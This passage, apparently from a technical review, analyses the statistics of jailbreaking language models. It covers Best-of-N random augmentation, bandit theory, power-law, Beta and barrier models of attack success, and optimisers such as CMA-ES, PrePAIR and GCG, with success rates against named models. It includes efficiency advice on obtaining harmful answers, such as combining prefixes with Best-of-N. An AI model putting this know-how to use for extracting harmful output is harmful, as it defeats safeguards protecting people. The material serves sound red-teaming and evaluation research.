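So far the searcher has known p for every candidate. With yes-or-no feedback, the only way to find out is to send each input many times. To compare two inputs with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of tries needed for each is about

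n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, between inputs with equal success rates, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 4% one then takes about 1,140 tries per input, or 2,280 in all. By comparison, fresh tries that work 2% of the time produce a success every 50 tries on average.

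The same problem arises at other low probabilities. Detecting a doubling in the success probability from p to 2p takes about 24/p tries per input, while getting a single success takes about 1/p. Someone who wants only one harmful answer would therefore have dozens before finishing the comparison.

Skipping the repeats can also make a searcher mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a searcher sends each of 100 candidates 50 times, and every candidate has a true success rate of 2%. With probability 83%, at least one will succeed four or more times, an apparent rate of 8% or better. The searcher would move to it and gain nothing. An optimiser that keeps picking the highest score can spend a long time recording gains that would disappear on a retest.

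This objection would apply even on a perfectly smooth landscape. But the effort required depends heavily on how the searcher makes the comparison, and there are several ways to reduce it.

Large improvements in success rate are much easier to spot than doublings. By the same formula, telling 2% from 20% takes about 44 tries per input. A searcher can also screen inputs quickly with ten tries each. An input that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, compared with 18% for one that works 2% of the time. If changes to an input occasionally raise its success rate this much, the searcher can ignore small differences.

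Sequential tests save tries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the searcher already knows that the old input works 2% of the time and only wants to know whether a new one reaches 4%. A fixed test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss needs about 390 tries. The standard sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs about 210 on average if the new input is no better and 240 if it is. That is still four or five times the 50 tries it takes, on average, to get one success at 2%.

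A judge that gives graded scores can help more. If two inputs' average scores differ by half the standard deviation of a single score, about 63 tries of each are enough to detect the difference. Graded scores help only if the responses differ in a way that is related to p. When nearly every response is the same flat refusal, the scores barely vary. The search may also raise the score without making a harmful answer any more likely.

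Token probabilities remove most of the sampling noise, because a searcher who can read them needs only one call per input. They don't help when no neighbouring input is better. Still, the 1,140 tries are needed when the searcher sees only success or failure, so they aren't an argument against iterative optimisation in general.

### Fresh draws as a bandit problem

Landscape theory usually treats the quality of each candidate as known. Bandit theory allows for noisy measurements of quality but leaves out the relationships between neighbouring candidates. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options called arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) covers the case in which the player never runs out of new arms. Each arm's chance of paying out is drawn independently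 from one distribution, which later papers call the reservoir.

An augmented request is such an arm. If it fails once, the player should never use it again, according to Berry and colleagues, because a fresh arm now has better prospects. This is easy to check for someone who wants only one success. After k failures, an arm's expected success probability is

E[p(1 − p)ᵏ] / E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

which can never exceed m, because failures make the poorer arms more likely. So a fresh draw is at least as good as any input that has already failed. Under these assumptions no strategy finds a first success sooner than Best-of-N, even if the searcher knows nothing about the distribution.

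The result depends on the arms being unrelated. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) states that the player knows of no distance or other structure connecting one arm to another. If neighbouring inputs do resemble each other, a failure is slight evidence against the inputs near it, which is a reason to try something further away. A searcher who sees only success or failure has no good input to improve until the first success, and one who wants a single answer can stop there. Local improvement can help such a searcher only if they have richer feedback or lessons from other requests.

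Results from other requests could improve the distribution that random tries are drawn from. Hughes and colleagues varied the spread of their audio augmentations and found that an intermediate spread worked better on Gemini 1.5 Flash than a narrower or wider one. Choosing the spread this way is a simple form of optimisation, although each later try is still drawn independently.

### When the input has to work again

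Berry and colleagues wanted the highest share of successes over a long run, which is closer to the aim of someone who plans to reuse a jailbreak. After a success, the player should use the same arm again. How long to stay with it depends on the reservoir. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a player who drops every arm at its first failure fails on about 11% of 10,000 tries. A more patient rule keeps the first arm that succeeds 100 times in a row or, if none of the first 100 arms does, goes back to the best of them. That rule fails on at most about 2% of tries, and no strategy can get below about 1.4%.

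Those figures don't apply to jailbreaks, because an even spread of success rates would mean that the average input works half the time. Berry and colleagues point out that the problem changes if even the best arms sometimes fail, since one failure is no reason to give up on an arm. They also assume that the player knows the distribution and that there is no penalty for switching arms.

Later work measures only the quality of the arm chosen at the end. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) studies how far that arm falls short of the best possible one. The player has to divide the budget between testing known arms and drawing new ones, and the best division depends on how common nearly perfect arms are. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) studies how many tries it takes to get close to the best arm when the player doesn't know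 the distribution.

A more modest aim is to find an arm in the top fraction α of the reservoir, as in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018). A searcher needs 299 fresh draws to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one input from the top 1%, and must then work out which one it is.

Successes make that second job easier, because they tend to come from good inputs. Suppose for simplicity that half of the successful recordings work 2% of the time and the other half 27%, in line with the median and mean from the audio retest. With m = 1.2%, finding a success takes about 83 tries. The searcher then sends the successful recording ten more times, keeps it if it works at least once, and otherwise starts over. This takes about 160 tries on average, and about five times in six the kept recording is one that works 27% of the time. Fresh draws with a short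 retest can therefore find a moderately reusable input in far fewer tries than it takes to carefully compare success rates of 2% and 4%.

For text, the case for local improvement could be even weaker. About half of the jailbreaks found on Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working at temperature 0, so a searcher who could set the temperature would need to find only about two, on average, to get one that was almost fully reliable. Local improvement is more useful when reliable inputs are very rare, as seems to be the case for audio, provided the edits can be gentle enough.

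The more often an input will be used, the more tries a searcher can justify putting into improving it. Raising the success probability from p₀ to p₁ saves an average of 1/p₀ − 1/p₁ tries for each harmful answer. Going from 27% to 80% saves about 2.5, so a search that takes 2,000 tries breaks even after roughly 800 answers. Someone who wants ten answers would use fewer tries by resending the 27% input. An augmentation that worked on many requests would spread the search over more answers, which is why Hughes and colleagues considered universal jailbreaks more valuable to an attacker.

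## How success grows with the number of random tries

An iterative search is only worth building if it beats plain random tries, so a good deal depends on how quickly those succeed. Hughes and colleagues measured this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request to models from 2024, at temperature 1. ASR rose as follows:

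| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

Sending each request once without changes gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 tries. Later gains were more expensive. On GPT-4o, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tries added 14 percentage points to the ASR and raised the estimated cost from $87 to $866.

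With up to 7,200 tries, the attack success rate ranged from 25% to 88% on images and from 59% to 87% on recordings. Hughes and colleagues estimated the rates for smaller budgets by resampling the outcomes of these long searches to simulate 100 shorter ones and averaging the results.

### What the random changes add

This success comes partly from repeating the request and partly from varying its form. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each request unchanged 500 times at temperature 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 tries of Best-of-N succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times as many as repetition alone, which must therefore have succeeded on about 7%.

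The paper gives inconsistent figures for two other models in this comparison. Its text gives Best-of-N a success rate of 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its cost table gives 66% and 57%, so the text probably has the two models reversed. The text also gives Best-of-N a success rate 22 times that of plain repetition on GPT-4o and 3.5 times on Sonnet. If those figures are reversed too, plain repetition broke about 19% of the requests on GPT-4o and under 3% on Sonnet.

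For recordings, the augmentations multiplied ASR by 3 on GPT-4o and 4.75 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For images, plain repetition never succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper credits Best-of-N with 56% there after 500 tries, which can't be right, because it reports only 33% after 7,200.)

The searches at temperature 0 also suggest that altered wording is the main cause of success for most text models. Success rates fell more for audio than for text at that setting. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the audio models filter their input heavily, which would remove some of the variety that the augmentations add.

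*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) states that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the N tries are genuinely different, through random changes to the input or randomness in the target or its defences. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by N. Its own main searches scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is weaker evidence that the tries differ, because a model can word the same refusal in many ways.

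### Why the average curve bends

For one request, let q be the average of p(x) over all its random augmentations. Each fresh try draws a new augmentation and a new response, so it succeeds with probability q. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of success per try, which makes the chance of at least one success about 60% after 90 tries. The chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 with every further 100 tries.

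ASR is the average of this over all the requests in the test:

ASR(N) = 1 − E[(1 − q)ᴺ].

Average ASR grows quite differently from the success rate of any single request. Suppose the requests fall into five equal groups, with q at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. ASR is then about 15% after 10 tries, 35% after 100, 55% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries adds about 20 points, roughly one more group's worth of successful requests. If every request instead had the average q of 2.2%, ASR would be 89% after 100 tries and almost 100% after 1,000.

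The example is close to the data. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of tries needed to break a request was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many requests needing 100 to 1,000 tries as 1,000 to 10,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out exactly which spreads of difficulty produce a power law. Suppose that close to zero the density of q across requests is Cqᵇ⁻¹, for some constants C and b. For large N, (1 − q)ᴺ is close to exp(−Nq), and the share of requests still unbroken is about

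∫ Cqᵇ⁻¹ exp(−Nq) dq = CΓ(b)N⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, a fixed number once b is known. After N tries, most of the survivors are requests with q below about 1/N, and the number of those shrinks as a power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in the average always implies this kind of tail.

They checked the explanation on the Best-of-N data. Individual requests followed the exponential curve, as they should if tries are independent, and the spread of q had the required tail for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Best-of-N broke it on every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and its ASR rose faster than any power law. (The original paper gives 94% for its Llama 8B model, presumably because reviewers had rejected some of the successes.)

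The exponent b therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Adding twenty nearly impossible requests will make the same model's curve flatter.

### Forecasts from a fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues had fitted their curve before this explanation existed. Their formula was

−ln ASR(N) = aN⁻ᵇ,

in which a sets the level and b the speed of improvement. If the formula holds, b should be the same everywhere on the curve. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the table above gives b = 0.28 between 100 and 1,000 tries and 0.27 between 1,000 and 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Flash it is 0.29 both times. GPT-4o mini speeds up a little, from 0.44 to 0.49, and Claude 3 Opus slows down from 0.40 to 0.32.

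Hughes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their grading. A search stopped when the automatic judge flagged a response. If a reviewer later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received its full 10,000 tries.

To see whether the formula could save testers money, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the final attack success rate (ASR). The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 across all models and input types. The forecasts were usually too low when the final ASR was high.

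One cause was that the resampling method gave a success probability of zero to requests that none of the 1,000 tries had broken. Hughes and colleagues instead assigned them small random probabilities, from the lowest rate seen on any broken request down to about a thirtieth of it. The error for text fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for images, the correction overshot by 32 points on Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

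A forecast therefore depends heavily on requests the tester knows almost nothing about. A request that has failed 1,000 times could have a q of 0.1%, 0.0001%, or zero. All three values are compatible with those failures, but at 0.1% about 10 of the next 10,000 tries would succeed, while at the other two probably none would.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled the requests instead of the curve. They assumed that q follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to q to the power α − 1. This is the tail that produces a power law, and the unbroken share becomes

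1 − ASR(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N⁻ᵅ.

Success grows faster when α is larger, although one remark in the paper mistakenly states the opposite. Making ten times as many tries divides the unbroken share by 1.6 if α = 0.2 and by 3.2 if α = 0.5.

The best of their forecasting methods needs only α and the ASR from a small test with n tries per request:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) (n/N)ᵅ.

They estimated α from how many times each request had succeeded in the small test. This uses more information than the first success alone and treats a request with no successes as hard without assuming how hard.

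Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they forecast the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract and the table of results give 1.66.) Cutting the test to 40 requests raised the error only to 2.9 points.

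The baseline was easy to beat because it takes each request's observed success rate at face value, so a request with no successes in 100 tries counts as unbreakable. When Best-of-N text augmentations were used to attack GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR after 1,000 tries was 92.6% according to one judge. The baseline forecast 77.2%, and the Beta model forecast 89.4%. Feng and colleagues' own method also did better than a curve they fitted the way Hughes and colleagues did. The 1.66 and the earlier 4.6 aren't directly comparable, because the models, judges and budgets differ.

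The same experiments show why the success rate on one try is a poor guide to the success rate over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack suffixes, did better than random text augmentations on the first try. The augmentations had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM under the same judge. A trained attacker can fall behind random changes in this way if it keeps failing on the same requests.

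Both the Beta model and the fitted power law imply that ASR eventually reaches 100%. Feng and colleagues point out that some requests might be unbreakable, for instance because a filter always catches them. If a share π of requests has q = 0, then ASR levels off at 1 − π. No finite test can confirm that a request has q = 0, because one that has failed 10,000 times could still have a q of up to about 0.03%.

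### From a power law to an exponential

In the opposite case, every request in the test set is at least slightly breakable, with a q no lower than some minimum q₀ > 0. The unbroken share after N tries then can't exceed (1 − q₀)ᴺ, and it must eventually fall exponentially. With q₀ = 0.1%, that limit is 90% after 100 tries, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe both cases with one formula:

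1 − ASR(N) ≈ C N⁻ᵇ exp(−μN),

where μ = −ln(1 − q₀). When μ is zero, only the power law remains. Their experiments drew repeated responses to harmful requests, with and without attack text that an optimiser had written, and didn't use random augmentations. Without the attack text, ASR followed a power law. With it, the failure rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell much faster, while a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

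Halder and colleagues explain this with a model from the physics of disordered magnets. In the model, possible responses form safe and unsafe clusters, and attack text shifts probability towards the unsafe ones. A weak attack leaves a tail of very hard requests that stay almost perfectly safe. A strong attack gives even the safest request a chance of failing on every try, so more sampling soon produces unsafe responses to the remaining requests.

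### The barrier model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and this reading of the exponential. His model treats a harmful response as the crossing of two barriers. Each request has a fixed barrier A, and each augmentation adds a random barrier h, which matters less at higher temperature:

p = exp(−A − h/T), or 1 if this would exceed 1.

The heights h follow an exponential distribution whose scale varies between requests. Five numbers describe how A and that scale vary and how they are related. Biroli fitted these numbers to tests with up to 400 requests and found that they reproduced ASR with an average error of 3.6 points across different numbers of augmentations and responses. Fitting two separate numbers for each of the 400 requests reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

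The barrier model differs from the Beta model on the hardest requests. In the barrier model, the logarithm of q roughly follows a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted curve puts the typical q at about 1.2%, and a request two standard deviations harder at about 0.04%. The lower tail thins out faster than any power of q, so the exponent b has no fixed value and rises slowly as N grows.

To check this, Biroli ran 10,000 augmentations per request on two Qwen models. On the 7B model, the exponent of the unbroken share rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. Forecasts of the unbroken share from the first 100 augmentations were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for the barrier model, 1.9 for the Beta model and 2.0 for a fitted power law.

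Those factors can exaggerate the practical difference. On the smaller Qwen model, the barrier and Beta forecasts were equally good up to about 300 tries. They diverged only after ASR had passed 99.9% under both, leaving fewer than one in 1,000 requests unbroken. The difference matters more for well-defended models, where many requests remain unbroken at large N.

The exponent also drifts somewhat in the 2024 results. When calculated from the unbroken share, it is higher between 1,000 and 10,000 tries than between 100 and 1,000 for five of the six models. It rises from 0.10 to 0.15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.20 to 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.38 to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini. The exception is Claude 3 Opus, whose curve the grading had flattened. The rise fits Biroli's argument but doesn't prove it. A Beta distribution with β in the hundreds would produce a similar rise before the exponent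 settled. So would the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted, because −ln ASR and the unbroken share are nearly equal only when ASR is high.

Biroli attributes the exponential to small test sets. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once the search has broken the rest, the curve follows that request's own exponential. On the smaller Qwen model, this happened at around 100 tries. When he used random subsets of the requests, the curves for larger subsets became exponential later, as his explanation predicts. With a stricter judge, the change to an exponential moved beyond 10,000 tries.

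This explains Biroli's own data well, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. They studied optimised attack text, which may really remove the hardest requests from the tail, and his model leaves out iterative attacks such as GCG. Repeating the subset test with optimised text would help decide between the two explanations. If the turning point kept moving as the list of requests grew, the size of the list would be the more likely cause.

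The evidence for the barrier model is also narrow. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of his augmentations added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outsider can't do. However, a test with character changes on one model gave curves of the same form. He set the noise so that a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of tries, a far higher rate than Gemini 1.5 Pro showed in 2024. The fitted numbers also depend on the judge, and for one model human auditors agreed with only 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts.

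### Fresh inputs or repeats of one input

Best-of-N sends each altered input once. A searcher could also spend the same number of tries on fewer inputs and send each of them several times. Suppose the searcher draws N inputs for one request and sends each M times. The chance that every try fails is

(E[(1 − p)ᴹ])ᴺ,

where the average runs over random augmentations of that request. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Since (1 − p)ᴹ is convex in p,

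E[(1 − p)ᴹ] ≥ (1 − q)ᴹ.

Raising both sides to the power N gives (1 − q)ᴺᴹ on the right, which is the chance of failure with NM fresh inputs. So fresh inputs are never worse for getting at least one success, and are strictly better when M is above 1 and some augmentations work more often than others.

The difference can be large. Suppose 10% of augmentations succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do, so that q is 2%. With 100 tries:

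| How the searcher uses 100 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 inputs, once each | 87% |
| 10 inputs, ten times each | 61% |
| One input, 100 times | 10% |

Repeating a single random input fails 90% of the time because the searcher has probably picked one that never works. The comparison assumes the searcher hasn't yet seen a success. In this example, an input that has succeeded once must be one of the good ones, so sending it again works 20% of the time, ten times as often as a new random input.

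The Best-of-N formula depends only on q, the average success rate per try. If q is 2%, the curve is the same whether every augmentation works 2% of the time or some work more often than others. In the first case, an iterative search has no better input to find. Even a growth curve that fits well therefore can't show whether better inputs exist. To find out, a tester has to send each input repeatedly and compare the success rates.

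The advantage of fresh inputs also disappears if one success isn't enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which makes the measured rate fall as k grows. Repeating one input then does better than trying fresh ones. In the example above, two fresh inputs both succeed with probability 0.04%, while one random input tried twice succeeds both times with probability 0.4%.

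Repeating inputs can also make better use of compute. Someone who runs the model can process an input once and then generate several responses to it. If processing a new input takes as much compute as generating a response, the budget for 100 fresh tries in the same example would also cover 50 inputs with three responses each, which raises the chance of success from 87% to 92%. For the smaller Qwen model, Biroli calculates that the best number of responses per input is about four when the two steps take equal compute, and about nine when processing takes four times as much as generating. If every call takes the same compute, whether its input is new or repeated, the best number is one.

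## Optimisers tried on fragile inputs

Hughes and colleagues inferred that iterative optimisation might struggle, and they also tested it in three searches over audio changes like those that Best-of-N uses. In each search, they looked for one fixed set of changes, such as a particular speed, pitch and level of background noise, that would work as a jailbreak for many requests.

### Stacking audio changes

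For manual stacking, the researchers tested each of six types of change alone, kept the two best values for each, and then tried all 716 combinations of two to six changes. They tuned the changes on 175 spoken requests and checked them on another 175. In each set, 75 requests were plain and 100 were jailbreaks that a language model had written for other models.

The best combination worked on 5% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is slightly better than the 480 random augmentations, none of which worked on more than 4%, but the best of many combinations tends to look better than it is. If all 716 combinations truly worked on 2% of requests, the best would still appear to work on about 6% of a 175-request set. On new requests, combining augmentations barely improved on the unaltered recordings.

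The researchers tried an automated version, greedy sequential stacking, before they discovered Best-of-N. At each step, the search generates candidates by adding one random change to those already chosen. It tries each candidate on a batch of requests and keeps the one with the highest ASR, or adds nothing if none of them helps. With 50 candidates per step, ASR on the 60 training requests rose moderately and levelled off after 12 steps. ASR on held-out requests did not rise, and most versions of the search ended below the baseline.

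The changes may have worked only on those 60 requests, but luck could produce the same pattern. Suppose every candidate has a true ASR of 30% and is scored on one response to each of the 60 requests. The best of 50 candidates would then appear to reach about 43%. Later candidates would have to beat that lucky score, so the search would soon stall without having found a real improvement. Sending the winning recordings to the same 60 requests again would distinguish the two explanations.

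### CMA-ES

The third search used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used gradient-free optimiser. Each candidate is a vector x that lists the values of the audio changes. The algorithm draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud with centre m, overall width σ and shape C, and moves the cloud after every round:

1. Draw a population of vectors, x = m + σz, where z is a random vector with covariance C.
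2. Apply each vector to a batch of spoken requests and record the ASR.
3. Rank the vectors by ASR and move m to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Update C so that the cloud stretches in directions that led to good vectors.
5. Increase σ if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

Shape C lets the search find two changes that work best together, such as slower speech with a higher pitch. Greedy stacking can easily miss such a pair because it adds one change at a time, and each has to help by itself.

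Hughes and colleagues ran CMA-ES on three sets of borderline requests, on which repeated sampling succeeded 40% to 60% of the time. The attack success rate varied with the augmentations but did not trend upward on any set.

Borderline requests help here, because if nearly every try failed, most vectors would tie at zero and the ranking would be arbitrary. However, yes-or-no results are noisiest when the success rate is near 50%. With 50 requests and one response to each, the standard error of an ASR is then 7 percentage points. If the real differences between vectors were only two or three points, the ranking would be mostly chance and the centre would move mostly at random.

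The researchers called these results preliminary and concluded only that their current implementation of CMA-ES was ineffective at finding a universal augmentation. They thought further work was promising, especially with token probabilities.

### One change for many requests, or a better input for one

The three searches looked for a change that would work across all requests. They did not test whether a single successful attack can be improved, which the fragile recordings had put in doubt. A search for a universal change can fail even when a search on each request alone could make progress. Suppose slower speech raises the success probability for half of the requests and lowers it equally for the other half. ASR over the whole batch would stay flat, giving CMA-ES no signal to follow, although a search on any single request would have one.

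A direct test would start from one recording of known reliability, edit it slightly, and send each version to the model many times. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to this by optimising recordings one at a time. It started from 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesiser. For each recording, it used Bayesian optimisation to adjust two numbers, one for the mix of audio changes and one for their strength. This method uses the scores so far to predict which untested settings are worth trying. The score measured how closely a response resembled standard refusals, so even a failed attempt gave some information.

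The results depend on the measure. The share of responses without a refusal phrase rose on all five models tested, for example from 61.1% to 73.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 23.5% to 31.4% on GPT-4o. But the share that a judge model classified as policy violations fell on all five, for example from 35.0% to 24.9% on GPT-4o. Responses also became less relevant to the request. The search may therefore have steered the models away from refusal phrases without eliciting more harmful answers.

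Even that reading is uncertain, so the experiment leaves the original inference open. The violation rates for the unoptimised recordings are identical to those for the full benchmark, but the other baseline figures are not, so the before-and-after comparison may mix different sets of recordings. Song and colleagues also compared their optimised recordings only with unaltered ones, which can't show whether random changes would have worked as well.

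### Prefixes refined by a language model

Hughes and colleagues had much more success on the same Gemini models when they changed the words instead of the sound. They adapted PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites an attack on another. In their version, PrePAIR, GPT-4o writes a prefix, and the researchers place it before four different harmful requests. A judge grades the four responses, and GPT-4o then revises the prefix using its earlier attempts and their success rates. The loop stops when all four requests succeed or after 30 rounds.

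Running this on Gemini 1.5 Flash produced 164 prefixes that had each broken at least three of their four requests. The researchers then tried the prefixes on HarmBench's plain requests, as text and as speech, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro as well:

| Target | Average ASR of the 164 prefixes | ASR of the best prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, audio | 33.8% | 76.7% |
| Flash, text | 5.4% | 37.7% |
| Pro, audio | 5.8% | 34.0% |
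| Pro, text | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The best prefix for Flash audio broke about three-quarters of the requests, compared with 5% for the best stack of audio changes. The averages include only prefixes that had already passed a test, so they overstate what a typical attempt by GPT-4o would achieve. Transfer was also uneven, with 44 of the 164 prefixes breaking more than 10% of requests on Flash as speech but none as text. The researchers found no feature of the wording that explained the difference.

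PrePAIR and CMA-ES may have performed differently because GPT-4o starts with a lot of information about how wording affects a model, and because some prefixes are so much better than others that four responses are enough to show it. The audio searches had a handful of acoustic settings to adjust, and perhaps no combination of them works on most requests. Richer feedback can't explain the difference, because with four requests per round, PrePAIR had only five possible scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25.

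It is less clear that step-by-step refinement caused the success. A prefix that works on 33.8% of requests has about a 12% chance of working on at least three out of four. If GPT-4o wrote 30 unrelated prefixes of that quality without using the scores, there would be a 97% chance that at least one passed the test. A control run without feedback would show how much the revisions added.

Some evidence suggests that optimisers helped. Hughes and colleagues found new prefixes more efficiently when they started from earlier successful ones, which suggests that prefixes similar to a successful one are often successful too. But they also kept adjusting GPT-4o's instructions by hand, so part of the improvement came from people. The method did not work on Claude models with text, so the researchers turned to many-shot jailbreaking for those, which relies on a large number of examples instead of repeated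 revision.

### Adding a prefix to Best-of-N

A refined prefix and random augmentation can work together. The researchers put one effective prefix in front of every request and then ran Best-of-N, with random changes to both the prefix and the request. The last column below gives the number of tries at which this combination matched what plain Best-of-N achieved in 6,000:

| Model and input | Best-of-N, 6,000 tries | With prefix, 6,000 tries | Tries needed to match plain Best-of-N |
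|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o, text | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, images | 31.6% | 70.3% | 353 |
| GPT-4o, images | 54.1% | 81.8% | 327 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, images | 45.3% | 100% | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio | 59.1% | 87.4% | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, audio | 70.4% | 94.3% | 24 |

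The prefix reduced the number of tries by a factor of 17 to 250 in eight of the nine cases, and by 2,000 for images on Gemini 1.5 Flash. (The gains quoted in the paper's main text are relative, so its "27%" for text on Gemini 1.5 Pro is a rise of 12 percentage points.)

A prefix can be useful even if it rarely works on its own. In the first row, the many-shot prefix alone broke only 6.3% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it cut the tries needed from 6,000 to 218. The image results are harder to attribute to the prefix, because the researchers also fixed the size and position of the text so that the longer input would fit. These figures exclude the calls needed to find a prefix, though one search can serve all 159 requests.

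In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues replaced the random audio and text changes with a prefix drawn at random from the 164 for each try. On Flash audio, this reached 50% ASR after three tries on average, 90% after 26, and eventually 98%. The best single prefix had reached only 77%, so different prefixes broke different requests. For text, the same approach peaked at 58% on Flash and 42% on Pro, somewhat below ordinary Best-of-N with 10,000 tries. Here the search had improved Best-of-N's pool, and random sampling covered the requests that any one prefix missed.

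### Gradient-guided search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search that is the strongest counterexample to the inference from fragility. Like the image search by Lin and colleagues, GCG tries to lower a loss that falls as a compliant opening becomes more likely. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens of the suffix, computes the exact loss for 512 of the altered suffixes, and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues cite the usual effort as 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 evaluations, for a suffix of only 20 tokens.

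One such suffix, optimised on 25 requests at once, jailbroke Llama 2-7B on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 held-out requests. On Vicuna-7B, the figures were 100% and 98%. GCG suffixes, which Robey and colleagues later tested, are brittle, so a jailbreak's fragility doesn't rule out finding it by iterative optimisation when feedback is rich. Both models are old, but this argument doesn't depend on their age.

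The same experiments show why it is risky to draw conclusions from an optimiser that fails. Zou and colleagues ran three older gradient-based methods on Llama 2. Two of them, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on at most 1% of held-out requests. The third, AutoPrompt, succeeded on 35% with the same number of evaluations per step as GCG. It differs from GCG mainly in that it fixes in advance which position in the suffix to change, while GCG compares replacements at every position. Before GCG, some researchers had reported that automatic search couldn't produce reliable attacks on aligned models. For the same reason, one unsuccessful implementation of CMA-ES is weak evidence.

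Gradients can also find universal changes in audio. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked SALMONN-7B, an open model that takes audio and text as input. They optimised a one-second burst of noise on four recordings at a time, then placed it before a fifth. The attack succeeded on 20% to 37% of written requests for hateful content that the model normally refuses, depending on the recording, and averaged 28%. A version optimised on all five recordings and played alone succeeded on 40%, compared with 8% for unoptimised random noise.

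This search had two advantages over CMA-ES, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It used gradients, and it could set each of the 16,000 sample values in a second of sound separately, whereas the searches on Gemini could adjust only a few properties of the whole recording. SALMONN-7B is also a small model built on Vicuna, which many methods can jailbreak, so the result is weak evidence of how well a better-protected audio model would resist.

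Like text suffixes, the optimised audio was somewhat fragile. Gupta and colleagues found that playing it through a speaker and re-recording it with a phone reduced the attack success rate more than any other degradation they tried, although many of the attacks still worked fairly often.

### Why some suffixes transfer

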